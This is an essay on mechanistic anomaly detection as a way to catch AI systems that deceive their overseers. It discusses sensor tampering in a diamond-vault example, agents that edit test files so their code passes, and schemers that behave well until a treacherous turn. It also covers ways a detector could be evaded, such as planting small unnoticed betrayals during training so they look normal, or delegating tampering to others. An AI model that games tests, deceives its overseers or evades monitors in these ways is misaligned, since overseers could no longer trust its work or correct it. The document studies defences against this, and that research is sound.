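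This in effect puts a predictor inside the explanation, so the agent no longer needs one. That is why, in the table, the detector flags both controllers when it explains the reward. But the low-voltage fault affects the loss only when it hides a theft. If that never happened in training, an explanation built to predict the loss might leave out the fault, and the detector would miss it.

If we explain the good footage by saying that the controller is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond, the explanation fits tampering just as well. The teleological explanations that Christiano set aside have the same flaw. Matolcsi points out that we explain a lot of the world by agents' goals, such as why there is food on the shelves of a shop. Filan raised the possibility of explaining the footage this way with Xu, who replied that the explanation would have to say how the particular action affected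 each sensor, and admitted to finding this area confusing.

### Scoring the output with a catastrophe detector

*Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center post on estimating a model's behaviour from its weights, describes a second way to score outputs. Developers build a catastrophe detector $C$, perhaps from several language models that investigate an output at length, which returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For a model $M$ with input $x$, the anomaly detector then has to explain why $C(M(x))$ is usually 0. If a new output gets a 0 for an unusual reason, it flags the output by setting $A(x) = 1$. Developers train the model to minimise

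$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\, A(x)\}\big],$$

which penalises both outputs that $C$ catches and outputs that $C$ passes for unusual reasons. Developers also search for inputs that make this quantity large. $C$ may be far too slow to run on every output after training, which is one reason to train the model against it in advance.

When $M$ outputs only a command, $C$ has to forecast what the command will do. If $C$ accounted for the low-voltage fault, it would classify the restart as catastrophic and nobody would need an anomaly detector. MAD is for cases where $C$ is wrong. ARC's plan assumes that $C$ is good enough that $M$ can fool it only by reasoning deliberately about how to do so. That reasoning would be a new mechanism in $M$, which the detector could flag.

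The forecasting controller fits this assumption reasonably well, but the learned-response controller doesn't. It fools $C$ without deliberating, because the restart is a learned routine for the controller and looks routine to $C$. For agents that may run on learned responses, ARC would need the stronger assumption that the model can't fool $C$ by accident or through a habit it picked up in training. The training objective wouldn't remove such a habit, because it penalises only what $C$ or $A$ catches.

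### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

The last way to score an output is to compare it with the output of a model developers already trust. Matolcsi calls this safe distillation and says ARC often assumed it because it avoids arguments about what counts as an anomaly. A trusted model $T$ solves problems slowly, with long chains of thought. Developers train a smarter model $U$ to solve the same problems much faster, but they worry that $U$ may behave well only until it is deployed. The detector must notice when $U$'s answer differs from the one $T$ would have given. It can take only about as long as $U$ does, so it can't run $T$. Matolcsi assumes that every problem has a yes-or-no answer, so that $U$ can learn to agree with $T$ almost all the time.

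Here an output can be anomalous regardless of its consequences. If a slow, trusted vault controller would have checked the voltage and sounded the alarm, restarting the camera is wrong by definition, and $f$ doesn't have to refer to the camera or the diamond. $T$ may have made a forecast to reach its answer, but it wouldn't need one for a task such as checking arithmetic.

The detector needs some way to find $T$'s answer. If $U$ learned to solve the same problems, as hoped, the information should be somewhere inside $U$ even when $U$ gives a different answer. This is plausible for the forecasting controller, since a detector might be able to work out from the controller's forecast of the theft that $T$ would have sounded the alarm. The learned-response controller may contain nothing that points to the alarm. But its restart is arguably an honest mistake, and Matolcsi's version of the task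 allows $U$ and the detector to make occasional mistakes as long as the detector is very likely to catch a betrayal.

Matolcsi's main objection is that nobody knows what to do with $T$. The vague plan was to find parts of $U$ that play the same role as parts of $T$, and use them to explain why the two usually agree. Matolcsi asks us to imagine that $U$ is a fast chess network and $T$ is minimax, the exhaustive search that defines perfect play. Minimax gives each finished game a value and works backwards from there. The value of an unfinished position $s$ is

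$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is the player's turn,} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is the opponent's turn,} \end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. If every position allowed 30 moves, looking just five moves ahead for each side would mean following about 590 trillion lines of play. A fast network can't be doing this, yet it may often choose the same move. Matolcsi can't imagine finding correspondences between the network's activity and parts of the search, and so doesn't see how a detector could explain the agreement or notice when the network plays badly on purpose.

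The objection is a good one, and chess illustrates it well because a chess program outputs only actions. The slow model consists almost entirely of forecasts, while the fast one might rely on patterns such as "a queen is worth nine pawns". That rule summarises a huge number of games and doesn't correspond to any single part of the minimax search.

ARC's view of such rules has changed. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* allowed that the relative value of a queen and a pawn might have no further explanation. The researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2026 says that ARC no longer believes this and expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to predict from a chess program's weights how much less likely the program is to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, and to do so more accurately than by playing out many games. This makes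 ARC's position easier to test, but it also requires ARC to explain something it might previously have left unexplained. The new position leaves open how to connect the network with minimax.

A detector might still catch deliberate bad moves without making that connection. It could learn how the network normally gets from a position to a move, and flag a game in which some other process overrides the usual choice. But then $T$ no longer defines what is anomalous, and the detector might also flag a good move that the network found in a new way. Matolcsi reaches a similar conclusion for more realistic cases, such as when the model answers immediately and the trusted model reasons at length or searches the web. $T$ makes the question clearer, but the detector probably still has to learn what is normal from examples.

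### Which tasks need a forecast

These cases suggest a dividing line but don't prove one. In the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post on its recent work, Winer says that ARC's plan needs a function that scores "model outputs (or perhaps states of the world)". For an agent that outputs only commands, the developers' choice between the two matters a great deal.

If overseers care about the output itself, or about how the agent produced it, they may not need a forecast. A detector could check whether a model still adds numbers in the usual way, whether a hidden trigger has overridden a controller's normal choice, or whether a fast model has departed from a trusted one. The hard parts are then explaining the policy and deciding what counts as a departure. An agent that runs on learned responses might be easier to check, because less happens inside it.

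If overseers care about a result they can see only through sensors, they need something that connects the agent's command to that result. The agent's own forecast is the best source when it exists, because it reflects what the agent knows. An outside predictor, a catastrophe detector or a set of learned facts can make the connection for any agent, but each may contain less information than the agent has, or less than training has exploited. A detector that reads only a policy with no represented predictions can't make the connection, however well it explains the policy.

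Software is a partial exception. Suppose an agent has to write code that passes a set of tests. Normally the tests pass because the code returns the right values, but once they pass because the agent edited the test file to skip the checks. Developers don't need to forecast what the code will do, because they can run it in an isolated copy of the system and include the run in $f$. The computation that the detector has to explain would then include the difference between the two cases, even if the agent made the edit purely out of habit. Many of today's agents write code, so this may be the most practical place to try MAD on agents. The approach becomes less useful when the code sends an email, moves money or operates a camera, because the isolated run no longer includes everything the code does.

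## Would it catch an agent that behaves well until it can betray its overseers?

An agent might behave well in training only because it expects its overseers to catch any misbehavior, then turn on them once it judges that it can succeed. AI safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and some call an agent that plans one a schemer. Testing can't rule it out, because a capable schemer will behave well on any test where it couldn't get away with misbehaving. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) also seems to depend least on finding a forecast inside the network in this case, since it only has to detect that something about the agent's decision has changed.

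### A choice that never varied in training

In the Alignment Research Center post that introduced MAD, Christiano imagines developers training a network to predict videos and ending up with one that wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, the network predicts accurately because it works out that it must do so to survive. After its release, it decides that deliberately wrong predictions would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips.

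The same parts of the network produce both the honest and dishonest answers, but Christiano hopes that the answers vary for different reasons. On trusted data, the answers differ from one video to the next because the network's beliefs about the videos differ, while its decision to be honest stays the same. In the betrayal, the answers vary with the network's strategy, and its decision to be honest may vary too.

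A simplified formula shows why this could set off an alarm. Let $b(x)$ be the honest answer to input $x$, let $s(x)$ be the answer that would most help the rebellion, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the network decides to be honest and 0 if it doesn't:

$$f(x) = c(x)\,b(x) + \bigl(1-c(x)\bigr)\,s(x).$$

On the trusted set, $c$ is always 1, so $f = b$. An explanation of the trusted data can therefore fix $c$ at 1, leave out $s$, and still account for all the variation. When the network betrays its overseers, $c$ is 0 and $f = s$, but the explanation still predicts $b$, so the detector flags the difference. If the strategic answer happens to match the honest one, the detector flags nothing, but that answer does no harm.

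In the interview with Filan, Mark Xu makes a similar argument about an agent that takes actions, an example Filan had suggested as a possible failure. Every time the agent makes a decision, it goes through the same plan: behave well on day 1, behave well on day 2, and so on, then take over the world on day 50. On day 3, it checks the date and behaves well. On day 50, it goes through the same steps, so its reasoning isn't obviously anomalous.

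Xu replies that the explanation of the agent's good behaviour would fail on day 50. Suppose training covers the first 40 days, and developers then use the agent until day 60. Anyone who looked at how the agent worked would notice it checking that day 50 has not yet arrived, and would ask why it had never killed anyone. The explanation would have to include the statement "this check always returns true". On day 50 the check returns false, so the detector can raise an alarm without knowing what the agent will do next.

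Christiano's detector has to track where the variation in the answers comes from, and Xu's has to detect that a value has changed, so neither argument requires anyone to read the agent's beliefs. The day-50 agent can decide when to act just by comparing two dates, without making a forecast.

This is encouraging for agents trained end to end. A controller that runs only on learned responses can't carry out a treacherous turn in the strict sense, because it never judges whether it would succeed. It might still respond harmfully to something that never occurred in training, but the condition for that response would have been constant on the trusted set, like the date check. An agent that does judge its chances must compute that judgement somewhere. In another of Xu's examples, the agent repeatedly checks whether it could get away with murder, and in training the answer is always no. A full explanation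 of its good behaviour would include that answer.

The argument also covers an agent that betrays its overseers at random. If it does so once in a billion decisions, there is about a 99.9% chance that a trusted set of a million examples contains no betrayal. The first betrayal would then use a mechanism absent from the trusted set.

Christiano extends the idea to a model with no hostile aim. Suppose an honest predictor comes to think it may be in a simulation built to influence predictors like it. It predicts normally most of the time, but at a key moment it concludes that the simulators are likely to step in and changes its forecast. Christiano expects this to be an anomaly for the same reason a betrayal would be. Overseers wouldn't need to have thought of this possibility to catch it.

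Some evidence suggests that a switch from good behavior to betrayal can be easy to detect inside a network. Anthropic researchers found that simple linear methods could detect from a model's internal activity whether a prompt would make it defect. However, they studied models trained to defect on a trigger and left open whether defection would be as easy to detect in naturally deceptive models.

### An agent that is always waiting

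Filan wasn't fully convinced. A person learning chess has to think about new things, such as tempo and position, but at a high level they reason much as they did when they learned other games. A detector that models reasoning at that level won't flag a new board game as an anomaly. But it may also miss a schemer's betrayal, because at that level the schemer has followed the same policy all along, which is to wait for a chance to take over and then take it.

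Xu called this an "extremely valid" objection and offered another version. A meteor is heading for Earth, and people want their AI to do something extraordinary to deflect it. A different AI sees the same meteor and decides to start a rebellion while everyone is distracted. Both AIs are responding creatively to something they have never seen, and it is hard to define "mechanism" in a way that would allow the first response but flag the second.

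In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends David Matolcsi's criticisms to its readers. Matolcsi objects that a schemer does whatever is most useful at the moment for gaining power in the long term, which means behaving well in training and betraying its overseers later. If "the usual reason" is the agent's motive, both the good behavior and the betrayal happen for the usual reason.

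Oliver Daniels-Koch raised a similar worry in an online comment. MAD seemed to assume that the agent was already aligned, because a misaligned agent could behave well on the trusted set for misaligned reasons and then attempt a takeover for the same reasons. Daniels-Koch later called this way of thinking about MAD somewhat confused, and thought it made more sense to expect the method to detect every abnormal reason by default, including deceptive ones, and then work on reducing false alarms.

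The objection shows that a schemer may behave well in every example in the trusted set, but never for acceptable reasons. Christiano's argument can survive this, because it requires only that the schemer chose to cooperate in every trusted example. The detector then checks whether the agent's motive has led to a new choice, rather than whether the motive is acceptable. The argument therefore depends on treating that choice as part of the reason for the agent's behaviour.

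A narrower description avoids this problem but creates another. Xu hoped that the detector could flag anything that was essentially constant in training and later took a different value. The year is one such thing, so if an agent's training data ends in 2023, the first date in 2024 breaks a step of the explanation just as day 50 does. Filan pointed out that a change of date can affect much of what a model does, and gave the example of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Users insisted to Sydney that the year was 2023, which users had never done in training, and it ended up arguing with them.

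The table compares three levels of description. It assumes that both agents have otherwise been doing their jobs as they did in training.

| How the explanation describes normal behaviour | A schemer acts on day 50 | An honest agent first sees a date in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does whatever serves its aim | pass | pass |
| The agent does its task, and its check for a chance to betray finds none | flag | pass |
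| Everything that was constant in training stays constant | flag | flag |

Overseers want the middle row, but to write it down they would have to know which of the network's many constant values is the check for a chance to betray them. Finding that out is close to asking what the agent is thinking, which MAD was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What could fix the level of description

ARC's scoring rule partly answers this question, because it raises an alarm if any one explanation of the trusted data fails on the new input. If "the network reports what it believes" is enough to explain the trusted data, the detector can flag a lie even though "the network does what leads to more paperclips" explains the lie.

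This deals with the constant motive only if the narrow explanation is part of the full one. In the formula above, it is easy to fix $c$ and drop $s$. A real agent might instead have a single planner that rates every option by how much power it would bring. Let $m(x)$ be the planner's rating of the best betrayal minus its rating of the best cooperative action. On the trusted set, $m(x)$ is always negative. We would like to replace the comparison with the statement "$m(x)$ is negative, so the agent cooperates" and keep the rest of the planner, which works out how to cooperate. But if the same computation both compares the options and works out how to cooperate, removing the comparison could break the rest of the planner. The only explanation that still accounts for the trusted data might then be the broad one, which also covers the betrayal.

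Even if we can separate the two, a change of sign doesn't imply bad intentions. Suppose an honest vault controller has never needed its siren, so on every trusted example it rated staying quiet above sounding the siren. The first time it sounds the siren, that comparison changes sign, just as the schemer's does. The rule errs on the side of raising an alarm, so its usefulness depends on how many alarms overseers can tolerate.

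Another possible answer is that "the agent does whatever serves its aim" isn't a proper explanation, because it names a goal, like the teleological explanations Christiano excludes. Mike Winer's Alignment Research Center post describes a mechanistic analysis as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against you. Looking at one neuron at a time wouldn't achieve this, since deception depends on how the parts of a network interact. Each piece would have to be simple and unable to coordinate with the others towards a bad outcome. An explanation built from such pieces would have to show how the network gets from its aim to an action, including how it weighs its chances, and couldn't treat "pursues its aim" as a single step.

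This seems right but incomplete. A planner in the network's weights is as much a mechanism as a date check is, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" that would determine how finely to divide the planner.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi asks which facts an explanation of a model's behavior may treat as brute facts, meaning facts it leaves unexplained. A language model that reads "Barack" will often continue with "Obama", and there may be nothing inside the network that explains why. But if the explanation also treats "the model behaves nicely in tests" as a brute fact, it can miss deception. If the model is scheming, the explanation needs to break that statement down into claims such as "the model wants power" and "pretending to be nice in tests will help it get power".

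A commenter who defends ARC's plan replies that training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from more general ones, such as a theory of gravity. The network reaches a workable balance as training reduces its errors. By the same reasoning, the commenter argues, if a search for explanations ran in parallel with training, it should treat as basic only what the model treats as basic. A deceptive model deceives on purpose, so its deception follows from something else, which the explanation should include.

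Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. Training rewards a network for performing well and may produce a schemer in the process. The search for explanations would also have to explain the scheming reliably, even though this doesn't help account for the network's performance. And it would have to do so without wasting effort on other things that are irrelevant to performance. Matolcsi allows that there may be a definition of "abnormal" that covers a betrayal without causing too many false alarms, but never understood why ARC believes that such a definition has to exist.

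Matolcsi's argument is the stronger one for now. On the trusted set, a schemer and an honest agent can produce exactly the same outputs, so nothing about those outputs would lead the search to find the scheming. Only the requirement to explain how these particular weights produce the outputs could do that, and ARC can't yet give such an explanation even for very small trained networks.

Xu's own response to the meteor example was to leave out the policy and check only the action's predicted consequences. That may help with sensor tampering, but it doesn't cover betrayals that involve no tampering, such as when a schemer expects to win openly and has no need to fool the cameras.

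### Small betrayals in the trusted set

The argument so far assumes that the agent never acts against its overseers on the trusted set. Matolcsi doubts that developers could ensure this. A schemer might take small subversive actions during training that nobody notices, and a later, larger betrayal would then have a precedent in the trusted set. Matolcsi thinks developers probably can't collect a training set that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no misaligned behaviour.

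Suppose a coding agent completes 100,000 trusted tasks, and the overseers approve all of them. In 200 of the tasks, the agent judges that no reviewer would notice and leaves a subtle flaw that it could exploit later. If the detector may leave out mechanisms that account for at most 0.1% of the approved work when explaining that work, it can't leave out this one, which accounts for 0.2%. It therefore treats "act against the overseers when they won't notice" as a normal reason, and may let the agent through when it later uses the same judgement to disable its monitoring. A limit of 1% would still catch the betrayal, but the detector would also flag many harmless mechanisms.

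With sensor tampering, developers know roughly what to keep out of the trusted set. But an agent's small betrayals need not resemble a large one, because the similarity lies in the judgement behind them. An agent that knew about the detector would even have a reason to commit a few small betrayals early, so that the detector learned to treat them as normal.

Ordinary cheating could have the same effect without any such plan. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed, or appear to succeed, at their tasks. He writes that nothing "conceptually surprising" has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get reward and one that would try to take over the US government; the behaviour only has to scale up as models get smarter. Christiano isn't discussing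 anomaly detection there, but if a takeover is a larger version of something models already do in training, a detector might find no new mechanism in it.

A patient schemer may be easier to catch in this respect. Christiano thinks current models focus on their immediate task and would take over only if doing so helped with it. A model with an ambitious long-term goal could look better behaved, because it would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. If it therefore never took even a small risk, the trusted set would contain no betrayals, and the day-50 argument would apply in its strongest form. An agent that cheats whenever it can get away with it is less frightening, but its betrayals are more likely to end up in the trusted set.

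Monitoring the training process might help with both kinds of agent. Winer hopes that whenever a model learns a new fact, ARC's method will add it to the explanation of the model. The estimated probability of a catastrophe would then take into account any science the model's plan relied on, even if people didn't know it. This would make the trusted set less important, but it assumes that ARC can recognise what a model is learning as it learns it.

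### What happens after an alarm

An agent has to plan a betrayal before carrying it out, so a detector that examines the agent's reasoning could stop the action in time. Waiting for people to come to harm would be too late, and wouldn't work if the agent had hacked every sensor that could show the harm. Xu expects that after an alarm, developers would take the agent offline, find out what it was doing, and retrain it not to do that.

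In a comment under the original post, Christiano describes how this could work from day to day. Developers have a process that they trust, such as a very thorough human evaluation, but it is too slow to use on everything. The AI does the routine work, and the developers use the slow process only to check what the detector flags, then add the results to the training data. If the model learns quickly, they shouldn't have to do this many times before it stops attempting betrayals.

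False alarms are less of a problem under this arrangement than when an AI has to find new ways to protect a diamond. Christiano therefore thinks that, for treacherous turns, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people supervise it. Suppose the detector raises a thousand false alarms in every billion outputs and catches one real betrayal. If each alarm takes a day to investigate, checking them all would take one person about four working years. That is little work for catching a betrayal, provided the investigator recognises it among the false alarms.

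A reader of the post worried that retraining would select for models that don't set off the detector. Christiano's arrangement reduces this danger because it trains the model on the verdicts of the slow process, not on the alarms. But the model could satisfy the new training either by giving up on betrayal or by learning to betray its overseers through a mechanism that the detector misses.

Christiano makes a broader version of this point in *Returning to ARC*. If developers detect bad behaviour, take back control and retrain the model, a model that acts to avoid penalties has a reason to prevent any of those steps. Christiano also warns that developers may have few good options once they know a model is misaligned. They could put more effort into training and monitoring methods, but these may have stopped working by then. They could also slow AI development, but this becomes harder to sustain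 over time.

The original post mentions two high-stakes cases in which even a correct alarm isn't enough. Briefly shutting the system down could itself cause a catastrophe, as it might if the agent were running a power grid. Or overseers might have no adequate way to judge the flagged action, since an alarm only points it out. Christiano writes in 2026 that even optimists about monitoring and control expect those methods to fail at some point, when people relying on advice they can't trust are unable to recognise malicious behaviour that someone has pointed out to them.

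The harm may also come long after the action. Winer counts sabotaging a newer model's training as a route to catastrophe, because the newer model might later carry out a coup. If the detector misses the sabotage, developers could then build a trusted set from the behaviour of a compromised model.

When overseers can't judge a flagged action, they can refuse to allow it. Refusing does little harm if nobody needs the action, but it could be disastrous if a meteor is on its way and the AI has found an unfamiliar but honest way to deflect it. The choice is harder if the agent acts faster than people can review its actions, because developers would have to decide in advance whether to block every flagged action automatically.

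## Would it flag a good action that no one has seen before?

A detector that flags every unfamiliar action may be acceptable when people have time to review the alarms. It is a bigger problem when developers want the AI to find new solutions, because the detector would flag a new way to protect a diamond as well as a new way to fake a picture of it.

### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

Christiano raises this problem in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center post that introduced MAD. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors to hide a theft. If no trusted example includes an attempted theft, Christiano thinks the detector could probably distinguish tampering from a clever defence. But it might work "too well", also distinguishing a clever defence from no attempted theft, and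 flag the defence and the tampering as equally anomalous.

This follows from the scoring rule, which lets the detector leave out reasons that account for at most $\varepsilon$ of the effect on the trusted set. A defence that never operated on that set accounts for none of the effect, so the detector can leave it out, just as it can leave out tampering, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Developers could add clever defences to the trusted set, but only ones they have already thought of and checked.

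It is unclear how strange a situation must be to cause a false alarm. Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition could count this as the usual reason the diamond stays put and still count tampering as abnormal. Matolcsi also expects constant false alarms from much smaller changes, such as a robber with a somewhat different drill, whereas others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish situations. Because there is no working algorithm to test, Matolcsi isn't sure this disagreement is meaningful.

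*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* presents a detector that measures how well trusted examples account for a model's output. In one experiment, the researchers gave photographs of house numbers to a network trained to classify animals and vehicles. When they mapped how similarly the network handled different inputs, the house numbers formed their own clusters, far from the ordinary images. This is useful for many purposes, since developers often want to know when an input is unlike anything in training. But it also suggests that a poor match with trusted examples can simply mean that something is new.

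The experiment is only a rough guide to how a detector would treat good new actions, because an animal classifier has no correct label for a house number. The house numbers also clustered separately from inputs that triggered a backdoor, so a detector might be able to distinguish different kinds of anomaly, though someone would still have to work out which kinds were harmless.

### The patient and the cure

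In a comment under the Alignment Research Center post, a reader, Vaniver, argued that in the typical important case, we want the AI to do something unusual. Someone who asks an AI for a safe cancer cure can't check that it works for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver accepted that there might be a normal reason for a patient to be healthy, but doubted that the same approach would work for a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to collect its energy.

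Christiano replied that we want the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but we don't want the patient to stay healthy for the normal reason. This seems a good answer for the cure, because the trusted set can include many healthy people, along with the scans, blood tests and appetites that usually go with health. The answer is less clear for a Dyson sphere, since nobody has examples of a working one or of the measurements it would produce.

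Christiano also defended working on MAD before solving this problem. Detecting tampering and betrayal is already hard in familiar conditions, and researchers may have little to say about unfamiliar ones until they have solved the simpler case. A detector that blocks some new mechanisms could also be useful, because the AI might still carry out plans that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the usual mechanism.

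Mark Xu was less positive about a method that works only in familiar conditions. In the interview with Filan, Xu said that such a method might deal with at least some treacherous turns, but that its version of eliciting latent knowledge would probably not be very useful. Xu thought the most likely outcome was that the whole approach would fail. If its basic ideas were right, Xu expected it to handle new situations as well, and would have been surprised if it worked only in familiar ones.

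### The normal reason for the picture

In Xu's version of Christiano's answer, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be in front of the camera for any reason. If the AI has to play chess against the devil to keep the diamond, the owner doesn't mind how unusual the game is, as long as the picture still comes from a real diamond and a working camera. The diamond stands for people who are alive and well, and an AI might have to protect them from a meteor with a shield that nobody has built before.

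The detector therefore has to ignore novelty in whatever keeps the diamond safe but flag novelty in whatever connects the diamond to the picture. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes a similar distinction for data in general, between errors in measuring a value and changes in the process that produces it. It treats the two as different interventions on a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. In the vault, a new defence changes the process that keeps the diamond safe, while tampering changes the measurement. But the vault's overseers don't have a causal graph with a variable labelled "diamond". At best, a predictor contains something equivalent, but they don't know where.

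A single sensor isn't enough to identify the normal reason for its reading. Suppose a quiet night keeps the diamond safe, and the camera then shows the safe diamond. If we know only that the camera usually shows a diamond, we could call either the quiet night or the safe diamond the normal reason. Christiano says this approach can't distinguish different points along the same causal path.

A second sensor can help, such as a pressure plate under the diamond that registers its weight. We can trace the causes of the camera's reading and the plate's reading backwards until they meet. They meet at the safe diamond whether the night was quiet or a new defence stopped a thief, but not if a thief tampered with both sensors.

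### Two sensors that agree too often

Xu gives an example with numbers. Let $A$ be 1 when the camera reports a diamond and 0 when it doesn't, and let $B$ do the same for the pressure plate. On the trusted set, a diamond is present half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If they were independent, both would be on 25% of the time. In fact, both are on 50% of the time, because the diamond turns on both:

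$$\mathbb{E}[AB] = \mathbb{E}[A]\,\mathbb{E}[B] + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.$$

An explanation of the trusted data has to account for the extra 25 percentage points, so it has to include the diamond's effect on both sensors.

Sensors also make mistakes. Suppose that when there is no diamond, each sensor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting one anyway, independently of the other. Both then make this mistake one time in a million. An explanation can leave out this case and still account for about 99.9999% of the cases where both sensors are on, above the 99.9% that Xu uses as a threshold. But if an AI disturbs both sensors to hide a theft, that explanation accounts for none of the result, which exposes the tampering.

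The rule so far would still flag a new defence, because an explanation of the trusted data can leave that out too. Xu and Christiano therefore also require the explanation to account separately for each sensor's reading on the new input. The detector then looks for an explanation that meets this requirement but doesn't account for both sensors being on together.

Suppose the AI builds a wall to stop a robber, which never happened on the trusted set. An explanation of why the camera shows a diamond now has to include the wall and its effect on the diamond. It also has to include the fact that a safe diamond turns on both sensors, because almost all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set depends on that fact. Together, these imply that both sensors are on, so the detector should not flag the action.

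If the AI tampers with both sensors instead, the explanation can include one disturbance that turns on the camera and another that turns on the plate, but leave out their joint effect.

| Why both sensors report a diamond | Can an explanation cover each sensor but not their agreement? | Without the extra requirement | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | no | pass | pass |
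| A new wall stops the robber | no | flag | pass |
| Someone tampers with both sensors | yes | flag | flag |

Xu admitted that this sounds absurd. If the camera is on and the plate is on, then both are on. The method works only if an explanation can include two facts without also including their obvious consequence. ARC's heuristic arguments might allow this, unlike an ordinary logical proof, because they treat quantities as independent until some part of the argument connects them.

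Christiano's version makes the missing connection easier to see. Let $s$ be 1 if the diamond is safe, and let $t$ be 1 if a robber tampers with both sensors. As a simplification, suppose that $s$ and $t$ are independent and that each sensor's reading is $s + t$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

If the diamond is safe half the time, $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ is 0.25. If tampering happens one time in a million, $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ is about 0.000001. An explanation can therefore drop $\mathrm{Var}(t)$ and lose almost nothing, while keeping the effect of $t$ on each sensor, but it can't drop $\mathrm{Var}(s)$. A new defence acts on the sensors through $s$, so it uses a connection that the explanation already needs.

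This partly answers an objection from Filan, who suggested that the AI's wish to make the diamond appear safe could be a common cause of both readings. In Christiano's version, tampering is also a common cause, but the explanation can drop its contribution to the covariance, provided tampering was rare or absent in the trusted set.

Xu's five-lever example, where three levers build a wall and the fourth and fifth each turn on a sensor, shows how the extra requirement might work. Of the 11 settings that make both sensors report a diamond, the detector would pass the three that build the wall and use at most one of the fourth and fifth levers. It would flag the seven that don't build the wall. It would also flag the setting with all five levers on, even though the diamond is safe, because the fourth and fifth levers are enough to explain the two readings separately. The AI could easily avoid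 this false alarm by leaving those two levers off, which would also save two dollars.

A harder case is an AI that improves the sensors. Filan imagined two people who watch camera feeds to check that humanity is doing well. The AI might keep them healthy, help them concentrate, or help them talk to each other. These would be good actions, but they could change how often the two people's judgements agree. Xu wasn't sure whether the detector would flag them. As a fallback, the AI could protect people from threats while humans did all the work of improving their own sensors. They could still ask it for familiar things, such as a strawberry that appears in front of them for the normal reason, but it is less clear how they could ask for a better camera.

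Filan pointed out that almost anything good an AI does could improve some sensor, for example by making electronics more reliable. Introducing changes slowly and collecting new trusted data would help, but would also limit how quickly people could benefit from the AI.

Christiano thought triangulation was plausible for simple explanations like those in cumulant propagation, but ARC mostly set the idea aside until it understood explanations better. The newer plan in *Returning to ARC* is to predict how a model will behave in new conditions. This plan wouldn't count novelty against the model, but it still requires explanations that ARC can't yet find.

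### Removing half of a plan

ARC also considered distinguishing tampering from honest defence by looking at what would happen if an AI carried out only part of its plan. Matolcsi thinks the idea grew out of triangulation. If the AI planned to defend the diamond honestly and overseers deleted the step where it locks the door, the robber might steal the diamond. The forecast would be bad but consistent, with every sensor showing that the diamond is gone. If the AI planned to tamper with two cameras and overseers deleted the step that affects one of them, one camera would show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal.

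Let $P$ be the set of actions in a plan, and let $h_A(Q)$ and $h_B(Q)$ be the readings a predictor forecasts for the two sensors if the AI carries out only the actions in $Q$. The test flags the plan if

$$h_A(Q) \neq h_B(Q) \quad \text{for some } Q \subseteq P.$$

In the lever example, removing part of the wall lets the robber in, and both sensors report that the diamond is gone. But any plan that uses the fourth or fifth lever has a part that turns on only one sensor, so the deletion test would pass only one of the 11 settings, the one that builds the wall and does nothing else. Triangulation would pass two others that also keep the diamond safe. Overseers might accept the deletion test's alarms on those two plans, since both include an action that interferes with a sensor.

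Matolcsi considers the idea clever and possibly useful, but doubts that it solves the problem. Nobody has a principled algorithm for it. An AI's plan may be a string of numbers that no human can read, so it isn't obvious what to delete. Researchers could make rough deletions anyway, or add noise to the AI's internal activity and look for signs of deception. Matolcsi thinks such experiments are very promising, but doesn't see why they need ARC's explanations. In principle, an explanation might show which parts of a plan to remove, but as far as Matolcsi knows, ARC never worked out how.

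The number of possible deletions also grows exponentially with the number of actions. Five levers have 32 subsets, but a plan with 50 actions has more than a quadrillion. Removing one action at a time isn't always enough. With all five levers on, removing any one leaves both sensors on, because either the wall or the pair of tampering levers still works. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this and thinks an efficient search could probably be found.

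Random deletions support this optimism in simple cases. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and a plan contains one tampering action for each of two sensors. If overseers keep each action with probability one half, they will keep exactly one of the two half the time, and the sensors will disagree. Ten random tries would all miss this disagreement in only about one plan in a thousand. A plan with many backup tampering actions for each sensor would be harder to catch.

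A more serious problem is that an AI could delegate the tampering. Suppose it pays people to alter both cameras. Removing the payment might mean that nobody touches either camera, and removing something irrelevant would leave both altered, so neither removal produces an inconsistent forecast. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the work.

ARC might answer by deleting parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation might include, as separate facts, that the hired people will alter the first camera and that they will alter the second. Removing one of these facts should make the forecast inconsistent. But explaining what hired people do requires dealing with their goals, which ARC doesn't know how to do. Matolcsi also objects that deleting "gravity is constant" from the explanation of an honest defence might make the forecast incoherent even though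 the AI did nothing wrong. Matolcsi admits to possibly misunderstanding ARC's proposal, and says that deleting parts of explanations might make more sense than it seems.

An honest AI may also have to protect the sensors. If a robber tries to steal the diamond and alter two cameras, the AI has to defend all three. When overseers delete the action that protects one camera, the robber alters that camera and the forecast becomes inconsistent. The test then flags the AI for protecting the cameras. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote about it.

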